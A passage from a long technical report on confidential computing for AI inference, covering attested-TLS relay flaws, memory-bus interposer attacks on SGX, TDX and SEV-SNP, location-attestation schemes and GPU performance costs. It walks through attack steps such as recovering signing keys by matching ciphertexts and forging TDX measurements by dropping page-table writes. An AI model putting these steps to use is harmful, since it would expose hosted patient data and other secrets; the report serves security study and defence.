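Work at the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, has moved partly in this direction. The draft that the researchers had attacked was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. A successor still attests during the handshake but adds a later check. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later check may prevent relays, and ask why the earlier one is then needed. Sardar also co-wrote a competing draft that attests only after the handshake, so he has a stake in the answer, although other participants have reproduced the attacks.

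Services could also tie attestation to the current connection without waiting for a standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which does this without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS library. The researchers tested it on confidential VMs running on processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

Miladinovic and colleagues conceded in their reply that Cocos AI's protection depended entirely on the private key staying inside the TEE, but maintained that it was secure under that condition. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objected to headlines that called confidential computing broken, because the researchers had attacked a protocol and not the chips or their signatures. His company, Anjuna, sells software that attests each enclave, gives it a shared secret, and then uses that secret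 to set up the connection. This stops an attacker who only forwards messages, because the attacker never receives the secret. But the secret also sits in the VM's memory, and if it lasts longer than one connection, an attacker with a side channel has more time to steal it than to steal Cocos AI's short-lived keys.

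## Physical attacks on server memory

An attestation report identifies the code a processor is running, but not who has physical access to the server. Since 2024, researchers with equipment costing between $10 and about $1,000 have read secrets out of TEEs, changed their data and forged attestation reports. Most of these attacks used an interposer on the wiring between the processor and a memory module. The attacks exploit two weaknesses in server memory encryption. It is deterministic, so identical data produces identical ciphertext, and it doesn't check freshness, so old ciphertext still decrypts.

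### Recognising data without decrypting it

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a closely related mode. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus both times.

A toy cipher could multiply the key by the address, add the data and keep the last two digits. With key 37 and address 12, the product is 444, so the cipher adds 44 to the data. The hospital's program stores a 1 at this address if a patient has a penicillin allergy and a 0 if not, which gives a ciphertext of 45 or 44. An attacker who records 44, 44, 45, 44 while the program handles four patients knows that the third differs from the others. If the attacker once submitted a record without an allergy and saw 44, they can read every later value at this address without the key.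 At address 13 the cipher adds 81, so the attacker needs a separate list for each address. With real AES, the two ciphertexts would look unrelated, but each would still repeat.

This works only for data with few possible values. Servers encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and nobody can list every block of text a doctor might write. But cryptographic programs often handle values from a short list, and a stolen key can expose everything else.

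To sign a message, a typical program first calculates a table of multiples of a public value. It then cuts a secret number into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from the table. An observer can record the ciphertexts of the table's entries and match them against the ciphertexts of the entries the program picks, as long as both pass through the same memory location. If each piece is four bits long, a 256-bit secret has 64 pieces, and each match reveals one piece. After 64 matches, the observer knows the secret number and can calculate the signing key from it and the signature.

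The Hacker News (2025) explained in its report on the WireTap attack that deterministic encryption lets an attacker break even carefully written constant-time code. Such code takes the same steps whatever the secret is, but the attacker can still recognise the data itself.

### Putting old data back

In the toy example, memory holds 44 for a patient with no recorded allergy. The program then records an allergy by writing 45. If an attacker restores the 44, or stops the 45 from arriving, the processor subtracts 44, gets 0 and reports no allergy.

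TDX's cryptographic integrity mode does not catch this either, because an old block's authentication tag is still valid.

### From $170,000 to $159

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, described an early attack of this kind in 2020. The attackers watched the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus to learn which parts of memory an enclave was using. The paper put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, according to a research poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues on their own later attack, *TEE.fail*. The poster also notes that companies relying on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment.

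BadRAM undercut that argument in 2024 with $10 of equipment and no interposer. Every memory module has a chip that reports the module's size at start-up. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers made a module report a false size, which caused the processor to expose a confidential VM's encrypted memory. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes.

Battering RAM bypassed those fixes in 2025. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory. Later the attacker flips a switch, and it "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt protected data or replay old data. KU Leuven, the university behind the work, put the cost at less than 50 euros and said the attack shows the underlying hardware is still exposed.

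WireTap, published at about the same time, only observes memory traffic. It extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. It then used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in enclaves, and obtain the secret from which the network derives its keys.

| Attack | Technology | What the attacker does to the machine | Equipment cost | Main result |
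|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | SEV-SNP | Makes a memory module report a false size | $10 | Access to a VM's encrypted memory |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Scalable SGX with DDR4 memory | Adds an interposer that listens | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Adds an interposer that redirects addresses | About $50 | Reading and changing enclave memory; replay of old data |
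| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Adds an interposer that listens | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key on Intel; stolen signing keys from a VM on AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Scalable SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Adds an interposer that drops writes | $159 | Forged TDX measurement; in TDX's default mode, a victim VM's memory |

The interposer attacks also require control of the host's software, which confidential computing already assumes the attacker has. Every TDX server uses DDR5 memory rather than the older DDR4, so TEE.fail and DDRop matter most for a hospital renting a confidential VM with an Nvidia GPU. The $159 price covers the parts for one DDRop board in a batch of ten, but not labour or research. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs, however, so a later attacker does not have to repeat the research.

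### How TEE.fail stole Intel's attestation keys

An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to run SGX or TDX. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one channel, so they worked out which addresses belonged to it and changed the operating system to put the data they wanted there. They also used page faults, as in the controlled-channel attacks on SGX, to stop the enclave at the right moments.

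The researchers attacked the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. They recovered its key by matching ciphertexts while the enclave was signing. With that key, they could create and certify their own attestation keys, then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on any computer.

The servers had all of Intel's updates, so attestation labeled them "UpToDate", its highest status. A customer who insists on current firmware, as the hospital should, would still have accepted the forged reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and describes a forged TDX report full of nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate.

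AMD keeps its attestation key in the security processor rather than in main memory, and the poster does not report that anyone stole one. On a Zen 5 server, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, running inside a confidential VM. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it does not protect against a board attached to the memory wiring.

**Borrowed GPU reports.** TEE.fail did not break Nvidia's GPUs, but the hospital's trust in a GPU depends on the processor's report. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could deceive the hospital as follows:

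1. The attacker runs the summarising service as an ordinary program, on an ordinary GPU with confidential mode off.
2. When the hospital's client asks for evidence, the attacker gets a valid report from a genuine confidential GPU in some other machine.
3. The attacker writes a TDX report with the measurement the hospital expects and a hash of the attacker's own public key, then signs it with the forged chain of keys.
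4. Both reports pass their checks, and the client encrypts the patient's record with the attacker's key.

The measured code that ties a GPU report to the GPU doing the work never ran. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. One of them, a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while its work ran without any TEE protection.

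### How DDRop forges a measurement

DDRop makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. TEE.fail's interposer needed second-hand laboratory equipment and had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker need not return. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read data from it.

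On TDX, the attack exploits the secure page tables, which only Intel's TDX module is supposed to change. The attacker starts a VM of their own with a backdoor in it. Its true measurement would give it away, so they change the measurement:

1. The attacker prepares a page of memory whose contents, decrypted with this VM's key, look like page-table entries.
2. The hypervisor offers that page to the TDX module as a new secure page table. The module writes empty entries over the old contents, and the interposer drops those writes.
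3. The module now treats the old contents as a genuine table. The entries let the VM reach any location in the machine's memory, including the structure in which the module stores the VM's measurement.
4. The VM replaces its measurement with that of a program the hospital trusts. When it asks for a report, the module signs the false value.

Cryptographic integrity mode does not stop this. Its tags detect data written with the wrong key, but the false table and the VM's control structure both use the key of the attacker's VM, so every tag is valid.

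In the default logical integrity mode, the attacker can also corrupt another customer's VM. Writing to the VM's control structure with the wrong key randomizes its settings, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debugging. The hypervisor can then use debug commands to copy the VM's memory, and restore the original settings afterward. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status does not change. In cryptographic mode, the tags detect this corruption. Cryptographic mode therefore protects a VM that already holds the hospital's records, but it cannot prevent the hospital from sending the next record to an impostor.

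### "Out of scope"

AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay, so it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

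Intel had already published this limit in 2021, when it introduced Scalable SGX. It has no patch, and told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how the memory engine encrypts data.

The AMD bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that needs physical access, this one letting an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD also called this attack out of scope, but released firmware fixes on 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. The different treatment suggests that AMD's response depends on what it can repair as well as on what it has promised.

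Sellers describe the protection more broadly. On the *Attestation Report* page it shows customers for each deployment, the cloud company Phala promises proof that an application is "protected from tampering by cloud providers or other privileged users". SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* likewise describes these products as designed to protect data "even from malicious insiders". Neither description mentions that the protection excludes insiders with physical access to the servers. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) responded to the vendors' argument by saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to cover.

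Schneier's point about the marketing and the chip makers' point about their technical documents are both correct. But a promise to protect data from the cloud provider can't mean much if it excludes physical attacks, which the provider could carry out in its own building.

### Who can reach the memory

De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways for an attacker to get a board into a server.

Insiders are the most obvious attackers. Technicians, system administrators and contractors open servers as part of their jobs, and replacing a memory module is routine. An interposer attack takes some planning, because the insider has to bring in the board, fit it to the right machine and control its software. The Ritual essay argues that so many steps would be hard to hide from colleagues in a well-run data centre. DDRop takes fewer steps, since after one brief visit the attacker can do the rest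 through software.

Suppliers handle the hardware before the cloud company does. Somebody could fit an interposer or a modified memory module in the factory, in transit or during installation, and guarding the data centre afterwards would not remove it.

States can compel a company to cooperate. The Ritual essay cites national security letters, US government demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters cover customer records, not the content of communications, so an agency that wanted a hospital's prompts would need a stronger order. A secret order of that kind could make the cloud company the attacker. The essay also speculates that a government could compel a chip maker to hand over the secrets behind a processor's signing key. *TEE Anchor* supports part of this, stating that TEE vendors know either the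 attestation key or the secret behind it.

On an AMD server that lacks the latest fixes, a cloud company acting under orders could use Mior instead of an interposer.

The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential VMs at Google until 2025, on a more modest aim. She considers removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, and sees the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". DDRop's parts are cheap enough to weaken even that claim if only the price of equipment is considered. The greater risk for a cloud company is that one whistleblower could ruin its business.

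### Tying a report to a place

For now, the best protection against interposers is to keep attackers away from the machines. According to the Ritual essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. A remote customer can rely on these protections only by confirming that the server is in such a building, which ordinary attestation does not show.

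The essay uses Google's cloud as an example of the gap. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential VMs, so anyone can download and run it on a TDX machine at home. The resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google does not sign anything that connects the processor to its own buildings.

*TEE Anchor*, from the Japanese company Acompany, describes a way to add that signature. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears either in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificate. When an organisation installs a server, it signs the processor's identifier with its own key. A customer's client first checks the processor's report as usual, then checks that the organisation signed that chip's identifier. In tests on a TDX machine, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, roughly a third as long as the ordinary verification. The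 tool also supports Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP and Arm's Realms, though the Arm tests used an emulator.

The method stops an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's chip and no trusted organisation has signed for that chip.

It does not stop an attacker inside the organisation. If a contractor extracts the key from one of a cloud company's TDX servers, every report forged with it carries the identifier of a machine the company has signed for. The contractor can take the key home and impersonate that server until someone revokes the key. *TEE Anchor* explicitly leaves such cases to the organisation's own security.

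It also claims that a location check would prevent relay attacks on attested TLS. This assumes that a VM's private key can leak only through physical access. Skyfall extracted keys from a VM's registers using only software, so the assumption holds only for machines with the right patches.

Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
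|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | A prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a TPM | Slower; a flaw in the TPM breaks it |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent members, who inspect the machine | Inspecting every processor does not scale |

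Intel's scheme is probably the most important of these for AI services, because it fits into the tools that customers already use to check TDX reports. The Ritual essay criticized Intel for publishing only a specification, but *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel was shipping the scheme with those tools by September 2026. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, introduces Data Center Execution Assurance, which also uses a security chip on the host to confirm where the VM is running. This confirmation takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

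### Revoking a stolen key

Revocation works only after somebody has noticed the theft. A listening interposer does not change the data, and the machine's attestation status is still good after the attacker removes it. The forged reports may come from a different computer, so the original server's logs would not show them.

Once a theft is known, the organisation that signed for a machine can withdraw its signature immediately. The chip maker takes longer to act, because someone has to report the theft and the maker has to update its lists. With Intel's scheme, the owner can also reset a server to factory settings. This gives the server a new identifier, so forged reports that use the old one fail.

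But neither step repairs the hardware. Intel could recover from Foreshadow by issuing patches and new keys because the patched processors no longer leaked. A server compromised by TEE.fail will still encrypt its new key deterministically, so an attacker with an interposer can extract that key too. Intel advises customers to use cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. The mode helps against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop attackers from stealing keys by passively observing memory traffic, as TEE.fail did. DDRop forges measurements even with the mode enabled.

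### What freshness would cost

A chip maker could fix both weaknesses by adding a counter to the encryption. In the toy cipher, the counter could add 53 on the first write, 106 on the second, and so on. "No allergy" then becomes 44 + 53 = 97 on the first write. On the second, it becomes 44 + 106 = 150, or 50 after dropping the first digit, and "allergy" becomes 51. An observer no longer sees the same number for the same answer. If an attacker puts back the 97 after the second write, the processor subtracts 50 and gets 47, which is neither 0 nor 1. A real engine would reject the old value because its tag no longer matches.

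The processor also has to keep attackers from restoring old counters. The first SGX engine's method would need extra memory equal to more than a quarter of the data it protects, and would slow down many reads. Chuang and colleagues describe the switch to deterministic encryption as a tradeoff for raising protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and call for research into designs that combine that capacity with non-deterministic encryption.

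A compromise with less overhead might protect only the most sensitive structures, such as page tables, VM settings and attestation keys, which take up a tiny part of memory. It would block the forgeries described above but still allow an attacker to replay a patient's record. Any such change needs new processors, so the servers that run confidential AI today will have these weaknesses for as long as they are in use.

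### Large clouds and anonymous hosts

Many of the networks that researchers attacked belong to blockchain projects, which often let anyone join with their own server. These networks relied on attestation instead of knowing who ran each server. But an operator can produce a valid attestation report from "an uncontrolled basement", as Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, points out. That operator has unlimited time with the machine and no guards or colleagues to avoid. They may also have a financial motive. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a TDX network that assembles Ethereum transactions, could see customers' pending trades and profit by trading ahead of them.

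A large cloud company has the opposite incentives. It earns far more from its reputation than from any one customer's secrets, and it is publicly known, bound by contract and has a building that auditors can visit. An interposer attack on the hospital's data is unlikely in such a company's data centre because it would require a corrupt employee, a tampered delivery or a secret order, whereas the owner of an anonymous host can carry one out in an afternoon.

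Having ten operators run the same calculation makes false results easier to catch, since one honest operator is enough to reveal them. But it makes secrets less safe if every operator holds the same key, since any of them could leak it. If each host independently has a 1% chance of stealing the key, there is a 63% chance that at least one host in a network of 100 will steal it. Secret Network shared one master key among all its validating machines, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking a single node.

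Some reputable hosts do not yet prove where their machines are. The Ritual essay found that Microsoft's Azure signed for the custody of its confidential VMs, while Google did not, though it was reportedly working on it. Smaller companies that rent out whole TDX servers, such as OVH and OpenMetal, did not sign either, so customers could not tell whether a report came from one of their data centres or from somebody's garage. Amazon signs for its Nitro enclaves, but these do not encrypt memory, so the customer has to trust Amazon entirely.

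After the 2025 attacks, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret Network now admits machines on Azure automatically because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. All other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

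## What confidential inference costs in speed and money

Confidential mode slows a language model when data or commands pass between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs almost as fast as before. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran 96,000 large matrix multiplications in a row on an Nvidia B300, which took 7.029 seconds normally and 7.038 seconds in confidential mode. But a test that mostly accessed GPU memory slowed by about 9%.

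Published losses on Blackwell GPUs range from under 1% of throughput (the number of tokens a server produces per second) to more than half. Most of that range comes from differences in software and workload. Most of the detailed measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing, including Yin and Wang's employer, Phala. These companies benefit from low figures, though some have published high ones.

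### A charge for every command

In confidential mode, commands from the processor to the GPU travel through an encrypted channel, which makes each one slower to send. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that sending one command to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds (millionths of a second) with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. The researchers, who work for the confidential-AI company Confidential.ai, used the same machine and disks for both runs and changed only the GPU's mode and TDX.

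A model generates text in steps, and each step adds one token to every reply in progress. The researchers served the model Qwen3.5-9B to eight requests at a time:

1. With confidential mode off, the server produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step makes eight tokens, so it took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
2. With confidential mode on, the server produced 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 milliseconds.
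3. Confidential mode therefore added 2.28 milliseconds per step.
4. The server sends about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds each, they add 2.2 milliseconds, which is nearly all of the measured delay.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers arrived at 185 partly by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds. Their synthetic test, which imitated a model that needs 181 commands per step, suggests that 12 microseconds is a minimum. Sending the commands one by one took 2.64 milliseconds with confidential mode off and 6.36 with it on, or about 20 extra microseconds per command. With eight GPUs in one confidential VM, the extra time per command rose to about 31 microseconds.

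Confidential computing adds the same amount of time to each step, however many requests share it. With eight requests, this made each step 50% longer. The researchers expect an increase of about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

A server can avoid most of the added delay by using a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU replays in response to a single command. In the synthetic test, recording the whole step as one graph cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times, but real servers seldom record the whole step. The Qwen3.5-9B test already used graphs, but the serving program, vLLM, split them at every attention layer, so it still sent its 185 commands. With graphs switched off, confidential mode cut throughput from 246 to 127 tokens per second.

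### Waiting for each token

After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor. An ordinary server does this in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the tokens pass through the bounce buffer. Even if the program requests a background copy, the processor has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle.

On a B200 running Qwen3-8B with SGLang, another common serving program, this wait reduced throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 39% with 64, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The fix moves the wait to a separate thread so the main program can keep running. In one test, it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

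With this and other patches, the larger Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% on one GPU with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst 6.5%. The drop from 39% to under 1% overstates the effect of the patches, because it compares an 8-billion-weight model with one nine times as large. Each step takes longer to compute on the larger model, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time.

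Yin and Wang's simpler remedy is to turn off vLLM's background scheduling. A B300 handling 128 requests to Qwen3.6-27B produced 4,522 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. Turning off background scheduling raised the confidential figure to 4,104. The change slows a server in ordinary mode, so operators have to choose the setting for each mode.

Yin and Wang also tried moving the wait to a separate thread. With 512 requests, this raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. The change closed about half of the gap. They describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the share of ordinary speed that the server reached. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs because they had the machine for a limited time.

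They profiled the slow server and traced almost the entire delay to about six small copies per step, which took 1.39 milliseconds each instead of 0.03. But combining some of these copies, or reusing their memory, cut the delay of nearly nine milliseconds by at most one. The copies probably spent most of their time waiting behind other transfers, which would explain why changing the schedule helped more than changing the copies.

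Speculative decoding can make the delays worse. It speeds up an ordinary server by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but it needs extra exchanges between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean (2026) found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that it raised the extra delay per token on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference.

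### Traffic between GPUs

Encryption also slows the NVLink traffic between GPUs when a model is split across several of them. On four B200s, it cut the speed of large transfers by 11–18%, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The operation that adds up partial results slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists it as 10%.

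The effect on a whole service can be much smaller. The same researchers served MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights but uses 6 billion of them for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048, confidential mode slowed the service by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using eight added cost but little speed.

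The overhead per token is higher for short replies because the GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt. A long reply spreads that overhead over more tokens.

| Reply length in tokens | Throughput lost on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

These figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. The hospital's 1,000-token record with a 250-token summary would be near the top of the table, so the headline figure of 3% is too low for it.

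Encryption may not be the main cause of the delay for small messages. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange between GPUs on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. They suspect that Nvidia's closed firmware adds a fixed set-up delay. Both teams found that confidential mode also disables multicast on Blackwell.

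Splitting a model across more GPUs means more exchanges between them. When Verma and Drean ran the large model Kimi K2.6 on B300s with unmodified vLLM, a server handling a single request in confidential mode kept 59% of its ordinary throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. Two groups of four would therefore lose a smaller share of their throughput than one group of eight, provided the model fits on four.

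In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, training on eight B200s with confidential computing on took 11–13% longer per step with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it took 24% longer, because the arithmetic got faster but the exchanges between GPUs did not. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18–21% when training all of a model's weights, and 30–32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination.

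### Why the published figures disagree

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely available benchmark, reported speed losses under 7% for most queries and close to zero for a 70-billion-weight model. But that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on an H100, so slow that a delay of a few milliseconds hardly shows. The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPUs and serving software have become much faster.

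The relative loss is larger on faster GPUs because they shorten the arithmetic but not the fixed delays. Yin, who worked on both Phala studies, and Wang found that the same serving set-up lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

*Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from ETH Zurich, measured performance losses of 4–8% on an H100 rented from Microsoft. The researchers ran Llama-2-7B with vLLM, and the loss shrank as they increased the number of requests and the length of the prompts. Intel supported the study and provided hardware.

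*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026), from Anonym, part of Mozilla, reported larger losses on an H100 rented from Google with TDX. The researchers sent ten requests per second to Mistral-7B and five per second to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput fell 15.0% for Mistral, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17.5% for Qwen, from 994 to 820. The researchers give the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by confidential throughput instead of ordinary throughput.

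Its waiting times also need careful interpretation because the servers were badly overloaded. Even in ordinary mode, they could finish only about 1.5 Mistral requests or one Qwen request per second. The average wait for the first token rose from 280 to 341 seconds for Mistral (22%) and from 395 to 504 seconds for Qwen (28%). These waits are all too long for a chat service, and the increases mostly show how much longer the queue became.

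A second test by Wang and colleagues, more useful for planning, kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever another finished. For Mistral, the median time to complete a request was 12–16% longer in confidential mode. For Qwen, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the ordinary server's throughput kept rising up to 40 requests in progress, where it reached 1.01 per second. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for a first token was 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode. An operator who copies the settings of an ordinary server can therefore overload a confidential one.

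Software versions matter as much as hardware. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 with a version of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM from early 2025. With prompts and replies of 128 tokens each, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 74% for one request at a time and by 35% for 64 simultaneous requests. Verma and Drean used a later version that Nvidia had adapted to confidential mode, and got the extra delay down to about 1% in some tests on a B300.

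The ranking of serving programs also changes with the version. Verma and Drean tested SGLang after Nvidia had patched it and found larger losses with vLLM than with SGLang. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), from Virginia Tech and MIT, found much larger losses with SGLang in tests without such patches. It also found that the time to complete a request often rose by twice the percentage that throughput fell, because requests spent longer in the queue.

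Twelve of the 14 results in Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* are below the "98% of performance" it advertises. The average loss was 4.9% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192. Nvidia ran the test on B300 GPUs with a patched version of SGLang.

| Source | GPU and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | H100 and H200; 8 to 70 billion weights | One request at a time | 0–9% |
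| *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025 | H100; Llama-2-7B | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | H100; Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | More requests than the server could handle | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Park and Thans, 2026 | Several models, with AMD and Intel processors | Batches processed offline | vLLM 1–13%, SGLang 3–66% |
| Yin and Wang, 2026 | B300; 26 to 35 billion weights | Continuous generation with unmodified vLLM | 13–28% |
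| Nvidia, 2026 | B300; Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

Confidential computing can have very little effect on the speed of a lightly used server. When Yin and Wang limited requests to 1.19 per second, a B300 running GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% of its performance, because it was idle between requests.

### Loading 140 gigabytes of weights

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on one B200, but the weights have to be copied to the GPU before the service can start. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a copy speed of 51.6 gigabytes per second without confidential mode. With confidential mode on, it reports about 10 gigabytes per second in one table and 3.5 in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

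| Mode | Copy speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |
| Confidential, higher figure | 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| Confidential, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |

Other measurements fall in the same range. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 gigabytes per second on a B300. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) measured an encryption speed of only 3.36 gigabytes per second.

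The type of memory may account for some of the spread. Programmers usually put data for the GPU in "pinned" memory, which stays in one place so the GPU can access it directly, but that advantage is lost in confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured 4–11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. At 15 gigabytes per second, the 140 gigabytes would load in about nine seconds.

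Adding processor threads doesn't help, because transfers within one CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU) run one at a time. Yin and Wang got about 34 gigabytes per second by running several processes, each with its own context, but creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds and closing them took another 3.9.

Slow loading software can add far more time than the encrypted link. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a file of about 63 gigabytes, with vLLM's default loader in confidential mode. A loader that prepared eight contexts in advance took 8.4 seconds. At those rates, 140 gigabytes would take more than ten minutes with the default loader and about 19 seconds with the other. Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold slowdown that Yin and Wang report doesn't measure how much the mode itself slows loading.

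The same slow path delays services that move the KV cache out of the GPU to save space. In one test by Yin and Wang, bringing back about a gigabyte of cache raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off background scheduling cut the wait to 413 milliseconds. Park and Thans found that swapping the cache in and out could make a request take up to 50% longer than recomputing it.

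### Running the model on the processor alone

A small model can run without a GPU, inside a confidential VM or an SGX enclave, and the matrix units (AMX) in recent Intel server processors make this practical. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested Llama-2-7B on a 32-core Xeon. Compared with running directly on the machine, SGX reduced throughput by about 5–6% and TDX by about 6–11%. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from using a virtual machine at all, since TDX was only 3–7% slower than an ordinary VM. Replies still appeared faster than the researchers' estimate of human reading speed, 200 milliseconds per word.

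Larger models performed worse. Llama-2-70B needed the memory of two processors and missed the 200-millisecond target. With two processors, TDX's overhead was 12–24% in tests of the smaller models, and SGX's rose as high as 230%. The processors encrypt data that passes between them, and neither TDX nor SGX reliably kept data in the memory nearest the core that was using it.

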